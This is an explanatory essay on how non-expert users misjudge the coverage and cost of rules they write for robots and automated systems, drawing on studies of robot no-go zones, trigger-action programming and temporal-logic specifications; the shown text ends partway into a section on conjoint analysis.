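# Why non-experts misjudge the rules they write for AI systems, and how feedback before deployment can show them the consequences

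## What a rule is, which cases it covers and what it costs

A facility manager can direct a warehouse delivery robot by drawing on a map. She marks the loading bay, and perhaps a corridor where staff take their breaks, as areas the robot must stay out of. Planning software, not the manager, chooses the route for each trip, using the map, the destination and the areas she has marked. Nav2's *Keep Out Zones*, a page from the developers of an open-source navigation package for robots, justifies the feature with nearly the same example, a courier robot that has to avoid the place where a forklift is unloading trucks.

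The manager is a non-expert user, someone who knows what she wants from a system but has no training in how it plans, learns or is programmed. Someone who writes a filter for a comment section, or decides which actions an AI agent may take without asking, is in the same position. They all write rules, which are statements that forbid, require or limit some behaviour (engineers call them constraints). A specification is everything the user has told the system about what it should do, including the rules. A user writing a rule can easily miss which cases it will cover and how much worse it will make the system at its job.

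Industrial robots are moving towards this arrangement. VDA (2026), the German car industry association, announced version 3.0 of VDA 5050 in April 2026. This interface lets one control system direct robots from different makers. Earlier versions relied on trajectories and corridors set in advance. The new version adds zones, such as restricted areas and one-way routes. Robots plan their own paths around these zones, so a person who draws a zone also changes the routes the robots choose.

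### Hard rules and soft rules

A hard rule is one the system may never break, whatever the consequences of obeying it. A soft rule is one it may break when the gain exceeds a penalty that the user states or the system learns. Version 3.0 of the VDA specification has both: a blocked zone, which robots must not enter, and a penalty zone, which has a factor between 0 and 1. A factor of 0 has no effect, and a factor of 1 means the robot crosses the zone only if it can find no other route. The definition doesn't give a way to convert the factor into seconds of driving, so a manager who enters 0.5 can't tell from it how long a detour robots will take to avoid the zone.

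Other systems make the exchange rate explicit. *CORNAV* (Ali Pour, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for robots on building sites that weights every step inside a soft zone five times as heavily. Four metres inside the zone count as much as about twenty metres of similar floor outside it, so the robot will go up to sixteen metres out of its way to avoid them. *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2020) expresses the penalty in units of time, which is easier to reason about. A rule's weight is how much time the robot would have to save for the rule's writer to let it break the rule.

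Systems also differ in how they combine overlapping rules. Where two penalty zones overlap, VDA 5050 applies only the higher factor, while Wilde and colleagues add the weights. Two mild penalties on the same patch of floor therefore amount to one mild penalty under VDA 5050 but a fairly strong one under Wilde and colleagues' scheme, and the manager would not be able to see from the map which scheme her system uses.

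Choosing the wrong strength for a zone can matter more than drawing the wrong shape. Ali Pour and colleagues took four hazards, among them unsafe temporary structures and unguarded edges, and deliberately labelled zones soft that should have been hard. The robot's route entered the hazardous zone in every trial. After a language model read the notes on each zone and changed the dangerous ones to hard, the route entered none of them. These four constructed cases show that a soft label does not keep the robot out when crossing is advantageous enough, but they cannot show how often real site staff mislabel zones.

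### Coverage, and two kinds of mistake

A rule's coverage is the set of cases it actually applies to. For the manager, a case is something like "this robot, with this load, at this spot, at this hour", and her drawing specifies fewer of these details than she might think.

VDA 5050 uses two tests for whether a robot is inside a zone. For blocked zones and speed limits, any part of the robot's outline counts, including its load. For penalty zones, only the robot's centre of motion counts. Suppose the manager marks a strip 0.9 m wide along one wall of a corridor 1.5 m wide, and the robot is 0.7 m across. If the strip is a blocked zone, only 0.6 m remains and the robot cannot pass. Under the centre test, it could pass with at least 10 cm of its body over the line. If the strip were 0.7 m wide and the outline test applied, an empty robot could pass, but the same robot carrying a crate wider than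 the remaining 0.8 m could not.

Software can shift the boundary too. Nav2's *Keepout Filter Parameters* warns that some planners use a shortcut when checking for collisions, so they keep the robot's centre out of the zone but not its edges unless the zone has an extra safety margin around it. Someone who drew the line right up against a row of desks would discover this when the robot hit one.

A false positive is a case that a rule catches but its writer did not want caught, and a false negative is a case that it misses but its writer wanted caught. One rule can produce both. The manager who blocks the loading bay because of the forklifts meant to block the area "near a working forklift", but she marked a fixed place. Her rule therefore also blocks the bay at night, when there are no forklifts (false positives), and does nothing about a forklift that is unloading ten metres further along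 today (a false negative).

That rule does not match what its writer meant, which is the first of two mistakes people make with rules. The second is writing a rule that does match but has worse drawbacks than its writer would accept. The manager may really want the robot out of the break corridor at all hours, but still give up the rule when she learns that it adds a minute and a half to every delivery.

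A mismatch between a rule and what the manager meant is easy to confuse with a rule that takes more time than she expected, because both can make the robot seem stupid and a false positive usually wastes time too. If she looks at a trip the rule has affected and thinks "I never meant that", she needs to change which cases the rule covers. If she thinks "I did mean that, but I didn't want to lose this much time", she has to decide how much lost time the rule is worth. A list of the cases the rule covers would reveal a mismatch but might not show how much time is lost, while a single figure for lost time would show the loss but might not reveal a mismatch.

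### What a ban costs

Performance is how well the system does its task, apart from the rules. Here it is measured by how long a delivery takes and what share of deliveries arrive. The cost of a rule is how much worse the system performs with the rule than without it. This definition leaves out the benefit the rule is meant to provide, so the cost alone doesn't show whether a rule is worth having. For example, a rule that adds 90 seconds to each trip may be worth having if it keeps the robot away from a blind corner.

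Hard rules have one property that holds whatever the system is. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, write the general problem as

$$\text{minimise } f_0(x) \quad \text{subject to } f_i(x) \le b_i,\quad i = 1,\dots,m$$

where $x$ is a possible behaviour (a route), $f_0(x)$ is what it costs (travel time) and each line $f_i(x) \le b_i$ is a rule. The solution is whichever $x$ has the smallest $f_0$ among all those that satisfy every rule. Adding a hard rule adds a line to the list. It can strike behaviours out of the allowed set $S$, and it can never put one in, so the new set $S'$ lies inside the old one and

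$$\min_{x \in S'} f_0(x) \;\ge\; \min_{x \in S} f_0(x).$$

The robot could take the best route under the new rule before the rule existed, so the rule cannot shorten its best time. If the robot's fastest route already obeys the rule, the best time stays the same; otherwise, it gets longer. A manager can put half the building off limits without slowing the robot if its fastest route never went there.

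This claim is about the lowest value the planner can achieve for the quantity it minimises, so measurements of other quantities can appear to contradict it. Ali Pour and colleagues compared the length of routes planned under all the rules with the length of routes planned without them. The average ratio was 0.988 over one set of requests, so the rules appeared to shorten the routes. But their planner minimises a cost that depends on closeness to obstacles as well as length, so it often prefers a slightly longer route with more room on both sides. A rule that pushes the robot off that route can produce one that is shorter in metres but has a higher cost.

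In the manager's case, the robot carries parcels from the store room to the front desk by one of four routes. The quickest takes 60 seconds and passes through areas X and Y. Another takes 80 seconds and passes through Y only, a third takes 85 seconds and passes through X only, and the longest takes 150 seconds and avoids both. She is thinking of banning the robot from X, Y, or both.

| Rules in force | Routes left | Best time | Cost |
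|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60, 80, 85 and 150 s | 60 s | 0 s |
| No entry to X | 80 and 150 s | 80 s | 20 s |
| No entry to Y | 85 and 150 s | 85 s | 25 s |
| No entry to X or Y | 150 s | 150 s | 90 s |

Each ban seems acceptable on its own, since one adds 20 seconds to a delivery and the other adds 25. Together they add 90 seconds, twice the sum of the separate delays, because the robot uses Y when only X is banned and X when only Y is banned. Someone who checks the rules one at a time never sees a delay above 25 seconds, and even adding the two delays would give her only half the true figure. At 200 deliveries a day, the two bans together add five hours of driving.

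Whichever ban she adds second also appears to add more time, although the final map is the same in either order. If X comes first, it adds 20 seconds and Y then adds 70. If Y comes first, it adds 25 seconds and X then adds 65.

The combined cost of two rules can also be less than the sum of their separate costs. Suppose X and Y lie one behind the other in the same corridor, and the only alternative is 30 seconds slower. Banning either one adds 30 seconds, and so does banning both. No general correction turns the costs of single rules into the cost of the set, and trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since twenty rules have over a million combinations. It is easier to compute the cost of the whole set directly, by planning each trip once with all the rules and once with none, then comparing the two plans.

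The four routes also show what "hard" commits the manager to. If she made both areas soft instead, with a penalty of 30 seconds each, the planner would add the penalties to the travel times and compare totals of 120, 110, 115 and 150 seconds. It would take the 80-second route through Y, which is 20 seconds longer than the fastest route. To push the robot onto the long way round with soft rules, she would have to set the penalty above 70 seconds for Y and above 65 for X. Drawing two hard zones therefore has the same effect as claiming that keeping the robot out of Y is worth more than 70 seconds on every trip, which she may well believe but was never asked.

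A ratio is more convenient than seconds for comparing whole specifications. Wilde and colleagues use the time ratio, which is the average time of the best routes under the rules divided by the average time of the best routes without them. For the manager's single trip it is 150/60, or 2.5. Participants' first drafts in the Waterloo robot study had a mean ratio of 1.81. With several trips, the ratio can hide a large slowdown on a single trip because it divides one average by another. If the rules lengthen a 20-second trip to 60 seconds and don't affect a 180-second trip, the average rises from 100 to 120 seconds and the time ratio is only 1.2, although one of the two trips now takes three times as long.

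The ratio also depends on which trips are counted. Wilde and colleagues compute it once for the trips the robot has to make and once for every pair of points on the map. The map-wide ratio is lower, partly because many pairs of points are close together and no rule affects the route between them. A tool that reports the map-wide ratio will tend to understate how much longer a specification makes people wait for their parcels.

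### Limits with a number

A ban is either in force or not, but many rules set a numerical limit, such as a top speed. For those rules, the question is how much is lost each time the limit is tightened.

Suppose the route includes 60 m of corridor and the robot can drive at 2 m/s. The corridor takes 30 seconds without a limit, 60 seconds with a limit of 1 m/s, and 120 seconds with a limit of 0.5 m/s. The first cut lowers the speed by 1 m/s and adds 30 seconds. The second lowers it by only 0.5 m/s but adds 60 seconds, which is four times as much delay per unit of speed given up. Someone who halves the speed, finds the delay tolerable and halves it again "to be on the safe side" therefore adds twice as much delay the second time.

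The shadow price of a limit, which textbooks also call the Lagrange multiplier, is the change in the best achievable result when the limit moves by one small unit. In an example from Brown University's *Lecture 10* (2022), loosening a limit from 5 to 6 moves the best value from 8 to 10, so the shadow price is 2. The lecture adds that a step from 5 to 6 is really too big, and that a step from 5,000 to 5,001 is a better picture, because the shadow price is a rate of change, like a derivative. The word "price" comes from economics. In lecture notes from Queen Mary University of London, a firm makes goods from limited raw materials, and the shadow price of a material is what the firm would pay for one more unit of it. In the manager's case, the shadow price is measured in seconds.

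For the corridor, the time is $T(v) = 60/v$, and the shadow price of the limit is $60/v^2$ seconds for each metre per second. This is 15 at a limit of 2 m/s, 60 at 1 m/s and 240 at 0.5 m/s. If the limit is now 1 m/s, the shadow price gives an estimate of 6 extra seconds for lowering it by 0.1 m/s, which is close to the true figure of 6.7. For lowering it by 0.5 m/s, the estimate is 30 extra seconds, half the true figure of 60.

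A shadow price holds only locally. As the formula shows, one reason is that the price changes as the limit moves. In linear problems, where everything is proportional, it stays constant for a while and then jumps. MOSEK's *Sensitivity Analysis*, part of the manual for a commercial optimisation program, describes the best value as a piecewise linear and convex function of the limit. Its graph is a chain of straight segments that bends only one way, so each further tightening of the same size worsens the best value by at least as much as the one before. MOSEK therefore computes each shadow price together with the interval of the limit in which it is valid. In a factory example from the lecture slides *Sensitivity Analysis 2*, each extra hour of labour is worth 16.67, so going from 1,566 to 1,728 hours raises the best result from 66,100 to 68,800. The slides also state that the price holds only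 within a range, and that a limit which isn't restricting anything has a price of zero. For example, forbidding a 2 m/s robot to exceed 3 m/s has no effect on its best result.

A second reason, which matters more for robots, is that the best behaviour can switch to something else altogether. Suppose another route takes 75 seconds. As the manager lowers the limit, the trip through the corridor gets slower until, at 0.8 m/s, it also takes 75 seconds. Below that the robot stops using the corridor, and tightening the limit further adds no delay. A tool that displayed only the shadow price would show 60 at a limit of 1 m/s and zero at 0.7, and a user could easily take the zero to mean that the rule causes no delay, when it has already added 45 seconds to the trip and stopped the robot from using the corridor.

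This second problem applies fully to bans, because an area is either banned or it isn't. *Sensitivity Analysis*, a chapter in the modelling guide from another vendor, AIMMS, explains that software still prints marginal values for problems with whole-number choices, but that their applicability is very limited. The guide leaves them out when it examines solutions to such problems. To judge a ban, the manager needs to compare the results with and without it, as she did for the four routes.

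### When no behaviour satisfies all the rules

Suppose the manager now also bans area Z, which lies on the long way round. No route is left, so the specification is infeasible, meaning that no behaviour satisfies all of it. The delay caused by her rules can no longer be given in seconds, and the time ratio is undefined because there is no best route under the rules to supply its numerator. The three bans block every route only in combination, since lifting any one of them would open a route again.

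It can take much less than three. Ali Pour and colleagues ran 89 requests against the work schedules of their sites, and 15 were infeasible. In 9 of these, a hard zone covered the robot's position, and in the other 6 it covered the destination. They found no case in which zones blocked the route between two open endpoints. This pattern may partly reflect the sites and schedules, but it suggests checking simple things first, such as whether a zone covers the charging station.

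Infeasible trips also distort the averages, because a ratio of route lengths can only include trips that have a route. On one floor of the building site, routes under the rules were on average as long as routes without them, a ratio of 1.000, but the planner found no route under the rules for 5 of 23 requests. Any figure for time therefore has to be reported with the share of tasks the robot can still complete.

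Soft rules avoid the problem because the robot can still take a route that carries a penalty. In the office where Ali Pour and colleagues tested their planner, a soft zone filled the only corridor between start and goal in 12 of 21 requests, and the planned route went through it every time. If those zones had been hard, the robot would have refused all 12 requests in addition to the 4 it did refuse. Whether that would have been better depends on what was in the corridor. When a zone fills the only route, a soft rule lets the robot complete the task but gives up the protection that a hard rule would provide by refusing.

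When no route is left, what the user learns depends on the error message. Under VDA 5050, a robot that finds it cannot reach a point in its order reports the point as unreachable, gives its identifier, stops trying and waits for the control system to decide what happens next. If the robot can tell on receiving the order that some point has no route, it issues a warning with the order's identifier. Robots may add a free-text explanation or a hint, but neither message has to name the zones that blocked the route.

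## Rules that do not say what their writers meant

When three bans leave the robot with no route, the manager finds out the same day, because the parcels don't arrive. But if a rule means something other than what she intended, the system still obeys it, and she learns of the mistake only when a case comes up in which the two meanings lead to different behaviour.

Much of the evidence on this comes from smart homes. In trigger-action programming, the user picks a trigger, such as the doorbell ringing, and an action for the system to perform when it occurs, such as turning on a light. The best-known service for this is IFTTT, short for "if this, then that". Its rules contain no code or symbols, so notation can't explain the mistakes people make about them.

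### Events, states and what happens afterwards

An event, such as "it starts to rain", happens at one moment, while a state, such as "it is raining", lasts. Suppose a user writes the rule "If it is raining, close the skylight". It rains from 2:00 to 4:00, and at 2:30 she opens the skylight by hand to let out smoke. A system that treats the trigger as an event closes the skylight at 2:00 and then does nothing, so the rain comes in from 2:30. A system that keeps checking the state shuts the skylight again as soon as she opens it. The rule also doesn't cover what should happen when the rain stops at 4:00. One person will expect the skylight to reopen, and another will expect it to stay shut.

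Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, asked 60 people online when the actions in trigger-action rules would happen. Just over half had never programmed. When a single event triggered the rule, 76% of answers had the action starting as soon as the event occurred. When a single state triggered it, only 37% had the action starting as soon as the state became true. Other answers had it happening at any time while the state lasted, and these were more common for "it is between 3:00 and 4:00 pm" than for "it is raining".

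People disagreed even more about when actions end. Actions that finish by themselves, such as sending an email or brewing coffee, caused little trouble. But a light stays on until something turns it off, and in IFTTT that takes a second rule. When the trigger was an event, 36 of the 60 (for "it turns 10:00 am") and 31 (for the doorbell) correctly said the lights would not go off. When it was a state, only 18 (for rain) and 22 (for between 3:00 and 4:00) got this right. Many people seem to assume that the action ends when the state does. These counts come from the paper's chart because its text appears to have dropped a "not" in its summary of the state triggers.

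Reading someone else's rule might be harder than writing one's own, so Huang and Cakmak had another 42 people build rules in an interface modelled on IFTTT. One task was to write a rule that sends you an email on days when you get to work on time, with work starting at 9:00. Half of the participants wrote "If I arrive at work and it turns 9:00 am". This rule requires both events to happen at the same instant, so someone who arrives at 8:50 gets no email. Only 12 of the 42 wrote a rule that works, such as "If it turns 9:00 am and I am currently at work".

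In another task, participants had to keep the heating off as much as possible but set it to 72 degrees Fahrenheit when the temperature outside fell below 40. Although 33 people correctly wrote the rule that turns the heating on, only six of them added a rule to turn it off again. The other 27 people's rules would have left the heating on indefinitely after one cold night. Some of them may have thought the second rule was unnecessary, rather than forgotten it. When the same participants read a rule that set the thermostat if it was snowing, 15 of the 42 said the heating would go off when the snow stopped.

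Participants worked on tasks that Huang and Cakmak had set, some of them ambiguously worded, so the percentages shouldn't be read as error rates for real homes. Nandi and Ernst (2016) built a tool that works out which triggers a rule needs from its action. They ran it on 96 rules that users of openHAB, an open-source home automation platform, had written for themselves, and it found too few triggers in 80% of them. But the tool analyzes only the code, and a rule with a "missing" trigger may still do what its writer wants. In Huang and Cakmak's second study, 8 of the 42 participants left the working hours out of a rule meant to report movement in the house while everyone was at work. Huang and Cakmak suspect that some of them were thinking of ordinary burglar alarms, which people switch off when they come home.

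### When one rule undoes another

A rule that works as its writer intended on its own can also go wrong when combined with other rules. *Toward user-centric feature composition for the Internet of Things* (Zave, Cheung and Yarosh, 2015) describes a front-door lock controlled by four features. From highest priority to lowest, they carry out manual requests from a keypad or panel, lock the door when sensors detect an intruder, unlock it when a resident drives home, and lock it at night. The lock follows whichever active request has the highest priority.

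Suppose a resident drives home, which triggers an unlock request lasting three minutes. At about the same time, a squirrel sets off the motion detectors behind the house. The intruder feature outranks the arrival feature, so the front door stays locked. The resident sees the alert, walks round to the back, finds nothing wrong and goes in by the back door, assuming that the front is still locked. Meanwhile, the alert clears while the unlock request is still active. Nothing now outranks the request, so the front door unlocks with nobody there, even though every feature has worked as designed. Zave and colleagues fix this by having the arrival feature cancel its request when another feature overrides it.

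They tested a version of this lock on 20 employees of a large American company, none in research jobs. Each read a 350-word manual and predicted the state of the lock in 20 scenarios. They were right 88% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and their comfort with technology made almost no difference. But an average can hide a scenario that nearly everyone gets wrong. *Locked or Not?* (Yarosh and Zave, 2017) examines the mental models behind people's predictions about such conflicts. *87% of People Got This Question about Their Door Lock Wrong!* (Yarosh) gives the question that caused the most trouble. You drive home with a car full of shopping, and five minutes later you are still carrying bags in. Is the door locked? In the study, 87% got this wrong, and nobody answered every question correctly.

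Under the 2015 design, the door is still unlocked if it is daytime and there is no alarm. The unlock request expired after three minutes, but an expired request isn't a command to lock, so with no other request active the lock stays as it was. Yarosh thinks people expect a smart lock to err on the side of being locked. As with the lights that stay on after the rain, people assume an ending that the rule doesn't contain.

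Faulty rules are also harder to predict than sound ones. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) identified ten kinds of bug, in control flow, timing and users' expectations. Its 153 participants saw a series of ready-made rules, half of which contained a bug. For most kinds, the bug made it harder for participants to predict what the rule would do. This makes it difficult to catch errors by having users read over their rules, because they are more likely to misread the faulty ones.

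### "Always", "eventually" and "until"

Engineers can avoid the vagueness of "if" by writing rules in a temporal logic, a formal language in which each word about time has one exact meaning. The most widely used, linear temporal logic (LTL), treats time as a sequence of steps. "Always closed" means the gate is closed at this step and every later one. "Eventually clear" means the bay is clear at least once, now or later. "Closed until clear" means the bay is clear at some step, and the gate is closed at every step before that one.

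Suppose the manager wants the loading bay gate closed until the forklift has gone, and writes "closed until clear". In each sequence below, the last step repeats forever.

| Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 onwards | Does it satisfy "closed until clear"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed, forklift there | closed, forklift there | open, clear | Yes |
| closed, forklift there | open, forklift there | open, clear | No |
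| closed, forklift there | closed, forklift there | closed, clear | Yes |
| closed, forklift there | closed, forklift there | closed, forklift there | No |

The first two rows are what most people would expect. The third surprises anyone who thinks "until" means the gate must open once the bay is clear, because the formula places no requirement on the gate from then on. The fourth surprises people who think "until" means only "keep the gate closed as long as the forklift is there". The gate never opens, but the sequence still breaks the rule because "until" also requires the bay to be clear eventually.

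In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) found both misreadings. They began the project after two of them watched a talk on robot planning whose introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Their participants were students on a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before, so none were lay users. In the translation questions, half of a class of 57 students and 9 of 11 students from a later class missed that "until" requires the second condition to come true eventually.

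Participants made more mistakes writing rules than reading them. The two groups of students got 23% and 24% wrong when turning formulas into English, and both got 47% wrong when turning English into formulas. The researchers got 15% and 28% wrong. The most common error in writing was to leave out an "always". For example, if the manager writes "carrying glass implies driving slowly" without an "always" in front, the formula constrains only the first step, and the robot may pick up a crate of glass at step 2 and drive fast with it.

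Four of the researchers' answers contained a subtler mistake. Greenman and colleagues asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on in exactly one step, and these answers amounted to "eventually, the light is on and from the next step it is always off". If the light is on only at steps 2 and 4, this formula is still true, because the light is on at step 4 and always off afterwards. The writers seem to have assumed that "eventually" refers to the first time the light comes on, but it can refer to any time.

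### Checking what a rule guarantees

None of this would matter much if people could look at a finished specification and tell whether it was safe. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested that. Signal temporal logic (STL) extends the same ideas to measured quantities and time windows, so that

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,60]}(\text{speed} \le 1)$$

means that for the next 60 seconds the speed is always at most 1 m/s. ($\mathbf{G}$ is the usual symbol for "always".) The 62 participants included members of the general public and people from research groups that work with formal specifications. Each saw 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid, with a starting position and a specification for the blue team's plans. They had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could meet it at all.

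Participants were right 45% of the time on average. That is a little better than guessing among three possible answers, but worse than the 50% or so they would have scored by always answering "valid", since half of the specifications were valid. They did lean towards that answer. More often than not, they were right about valid specifications and wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan. That is a natural but poor way to check a rule, because if the manager imagines a trip that goes well under her rules, she learns nothing about the bad trips they also allow.

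Training helped only modestly. Familiarity with formal methods correlated with the score at 0.28, and scores still varied a good deal among people who called themselves familiar. The researchers whom Greenman and colleagues surveyed did better than the students, but they had volunteered and each answered only a sample of the questions, so the gap isn't a clean measure of the effect of training. Confidence was almost useless for telling whether an answer was right. In Siu and colleagues' study, people were slightly more confident when they were right, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 who were familiar with formal methods were highly confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. A tool that asks "Are you sure?" and relies on the reply will therefore let most of these errors through.

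### What plain language fixes

Siu and colleagues showed each specification in one of three forms: the raw formula, a decision tree, or indented English text with every symbol spelled out. Participants tended to prefer the text, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't fully explain their mistakes. However, the text kept the formula's structure and did not phrase the rules as a person naturally would.

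Plain language should be more helpful to people who write rules. It should remove the errors that a translator who knows the notation perfectly could avoid without asking the user any questions. If the user's sentence begins "whenever", the translator will supply the "always" that the user might have left out of a formula. The translator would also avoid misplaced brackets and a mistake that Greenman and colleagues traced to the word "after". In the version of LTL their students used, "after Red" means that red is on at the next step, but some students wrote "Red after (not Red)", as they would in English, and the software accepted it with a different meaning. A user study of AutoTap gives some support for the idea that plain language helps. AutoTap lets novices state properties they want their devices to have and translates these into LTL, and novices made significantly fewer mistakes with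 it than when they wrote trigger-action rules themselves.

Even a perfect translator can't supply what a sentence leaves out. Greenman and colleagues used the phrase "Blue will turn on" to mean that the blue light is on now or later. Some students reasonably took it to mean that the light is off and then comes on. In one class, 18 formulas correctly translated an unintended reading. Other students assumed that a light would stay as it was unless the formula mentioned a change, but in LTL anything a formula doesn't mention can vary freely.

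Language models are now used to translate ordinary sentences into STL, as in *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) and *ReasonSTL* (2026). The target languages require the translator to make decisions that the original sentence may leave open. In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, every operator about time must have an explicit interval, so the translator has to supply one even when the sentence gives no deadline, if only "from now on, for ever". The benchmark used with *ReasonSTL* has separate terms for a quantity rising or falling past a threshold, so the translator has to choose between "is above" and "goes above".

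Suppose the manager tells such a system, "When a forklift is working in the bay, keep the robot out for ten minutes." One possible translation is

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,\infty)}\big(\text{forklift starts} \rightarrow \mathbf{G}_{[0,600]}\,\text{robot outside}\big)$$

and another is

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,\infty)}\big(\text{forklift working} \rightarrow \mathbf{G}_{[0,600]}\,\text{robot outside}\big).$$

If the forklift works for 25 minutes, the first formula lets the robot in after ten minutes, while the forklift still has 15 minutes of work left. The second restarts the ten-minute wait at every moment the forklift is working, so the robot stays out for 35 minutes. Both are defensible translations of the manager's sentence. A test that compares the system's output with a reference formula would mark one of them wrong, but it couldn't show which one she meant. To find out which errors survive translation,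 researchers would have to establish what users wanted in particular cases and check the formulas against that. A better model should make fewer mistakes with brackets and operators, but it can't identify an intention the user never expressed without prompting the user for it.

More careful wording closes part of the gap. Zancanaro et al. (2022) found in a qualitative study that using "when" for events and "while" for states helped people tell the two apart. In *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, a later study of 85 non-programmers, participants liked "when" for events, but it may not have helped them distinguish events from states any better than "if" did. A tool that only replaces "if" with "when" may therefore produce rules that sound more precise to their writers but are no better understood.

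Telling people how the system will treat their rule looks more promising. Zancanaro et al. found some evidence that participants were better at spotting rules that would not do what they were meant to do when they had an explicit description of how the system evaluates and activates rules. Huang and Cakmak propose giving this information as the user writes. When a user adds an action that lasts, such as turning on the heating, the tool would warn that the action won't stop by itself and offer to create the rule that stops it. They hadn't tested the idea.

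Such a tool should offer the second rule rather than add it without asking, because someone may want the skylight to stay shut after the rain. In a survey of 447 people recruited through Prolific, participants did not always object to the patterns that security tools flag as faults in trigger-action rules.

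## Rules that cost more than their writers expected

A rule can cover exactly the cases its writer had in mind and still slow the system down more than she would accept. In two studies of this problem at the University of Waterloo in Canada, people directed a simulated warehouse robot by drawing rules on a map. Blidaru's master's thesis, *Assessing user specifications of robot behaviour for material transport tasks* (2019), describes both studies. The first also appeared as a paper by Blidaru, Smith and Kulić, *Assessing user specifications for robot task planning* (2018), and the second seems to be the study that Wilde and colleagues published in 2020.

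### Two studies of rules drawn on a map

The eight participants in the first study were Waterloo students, six of them undergraduates. Each played the manager of a robot fleet in a building with a busy lobby in the middle and a machine-only hallway on either side. The robot had to be able to make nine trips, from each of three starting points to each of three end points. Participants could draw no-go zones, which the robot never entered, and one-way or two-way roads. The robot could not drive against the direction of a road, and the planner penalized driving on roads less than driving on open floor. After some practice, participants drew until they were satisfied, drove the robot by remote control along one of the nine trips, and rated how well they had specified the task.

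Blidaru and colleagues measured the cost of the rules as a loss of efficiency,

$$\text{LoE} = \frac{d_s - d_b}{d_b},$$

where $d_s$ is the length of the shortest route under the rules and $d_b$ its length without them. If the rules turn a 60-metre trip into an 80-metre one, the loss is 33%.

They also measured what the rules might gain, which is a more predictable robot. One measure was entropy, a standard way to quantify uncertainty. It treats the robot's next step from each point as a random choice among the neighbouring points, with cheaper steps more likely, and computes

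$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

from the probabilities $p_j$. On open floor the robot has four equally likely steps, and the entropy is 2. On a one-way road, with the settings used in the paper, it continues along the road with probability 2/3, leaves on either side with probability 1/6 each and never turns back, so the entropy is about 1.25. Adding up the values for all points gives a figure for the whole map. The other measure counts the points that lie on any of the shortest routes for the nine trips. If the count is low, people have fewer places where they might meet the robot.

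Although everyone had the same instructions, the results varied widely. Participants drew 23 zones and roads on average, with a standard deviation of 11, and covered about half of the map. Seven of the eight sets of rules lengthened the nine trips by 16% on average, and three of these added less than 10%. Under the eighth, the robot couldn't reach all the end points from all the starting points. The participant who drew it didn't notice, and the test drive didn't reveal the problem because it covered only one trip.

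Participants' self-ratings did not reflect any of this. The three participants with the most efficient rules rated themselves 7.3 out of 10 on average, while the four with less efficient rules averaged 8.8. With so few people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. But the participant whose robot couldn't complete its task gave a rating only slightly below 7.3, so a tool can't treat a rating of 7 as evidence that the robot will reach its destination.

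The second study had 31 participants, 10 of whom had used the system before. They could also draw speed-limit zones, where the robot had to drive at half speed. Wilde and colleagues told them to write as many or as few rules as they thought necessary. Everyone wrote at least 10, and one person wrote 38. The mean time ratio was 1.81, which can't be compared with the 16% from the first study because that study measured distance, on a different map and without speed limits. Novices and experienced participants had similar medians, but novices wrote more of the specifications that made the robot very slow.

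After each stage of the session, participants rated how well they had specified the robot's behaviour, and the average ratings stayed between 7.5 and 7.9. But after the stage in which they compared routes, people who had written more rules tended to rate themselves lower (a correlation of −0.65), perhaps because they had started to see the effects of their rules.

Participants in both studies were asked how well they had done, but not how many seconds their rules would add. The results therefore show that people write slow rules and that their satisfaction is a poor guide to speed, but not that they expected a smaller delay than they got. Most participants were also students, who would never have to wait for one of the parcels.

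### Importance and the range at stake

If asked why the robot must stay out of the break corridor, the manager would probably say that it is important for staff to have their breaks. Decision analysts have studied what people mean by "important" because many scoring methods depend on it. An analyst scores each option on several attributes, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. If the worst option on an attribute always scores 0 and the best always scores 10, the weight has to depend on how much those two options differ on that attribute.

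*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) shows how a small price difference can decide a choice when prices are scored only relative to the options being compared. In its example, a car buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Stretching this $200 gap over the full scale gives the cheapest car 7 points in total and the most expensive one 3, although the most expensive is the best on everything but price.

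Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied attribute ranges and checked whether people changed their weights to match. People adjusted too little with both methods tested. Monat gives their results as 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34, on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means the right amount.

Later experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) found that the form of the question makes a large difference. The index was only 0.12 when people stated importance directly, but between 0.63 and 0.78 when they had to trade one attribute against another.

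Other results are mixed. Monat cites a study in which graduate students' weights shifted with the range of apartment rents. In another series of six experiments, five found no sensitivity to the range, while the sixth, which used invented scales that meant nothing to the participants, found a good deal. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility Measurement?*, suggested that people answer with some plausible range in mind and see no reason to change it for one particular set of options. On that view, "breaks are important" is a good statement of a general attitude, but it doesn't settle whether to accept a particular detour.

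For rule writing, this predicts that the manager will ban the corridor whether the detour takes 5 seconds or 90. That is an inference, because these experiments were about weights, and the Waterloo studies used only one map each, so they couldn't compare short detours with long ones. A researcher could test the prediction by giving two groups the same floor plan, with a longer detour for one group, and comparing how many bans each group writes.

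The experiments also differ from the manager's situation because their participants could see the range, and she usually can't. The finding therefore applies best to a manager whose tool has just displayed "adds 90 seconds per trip", and it suggests that she may give the number less weight than she should. Fischer's results suggest asking her to compare the benefit and the delay directly, for example by asking whether an undisturbed corridor is worth 90 seconds on every delivery.

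### Calling something unacceptable and then choosing it

Market researchers encountered a version of the hard rule decades ago. In conjoint analysis, respondents judge descriptions of whole products, and the researcher works out from their answers how much each feature is worth to them. To shorten the interview, some researchers first ask which features are completely unacceptable, then leave out every product that has one.

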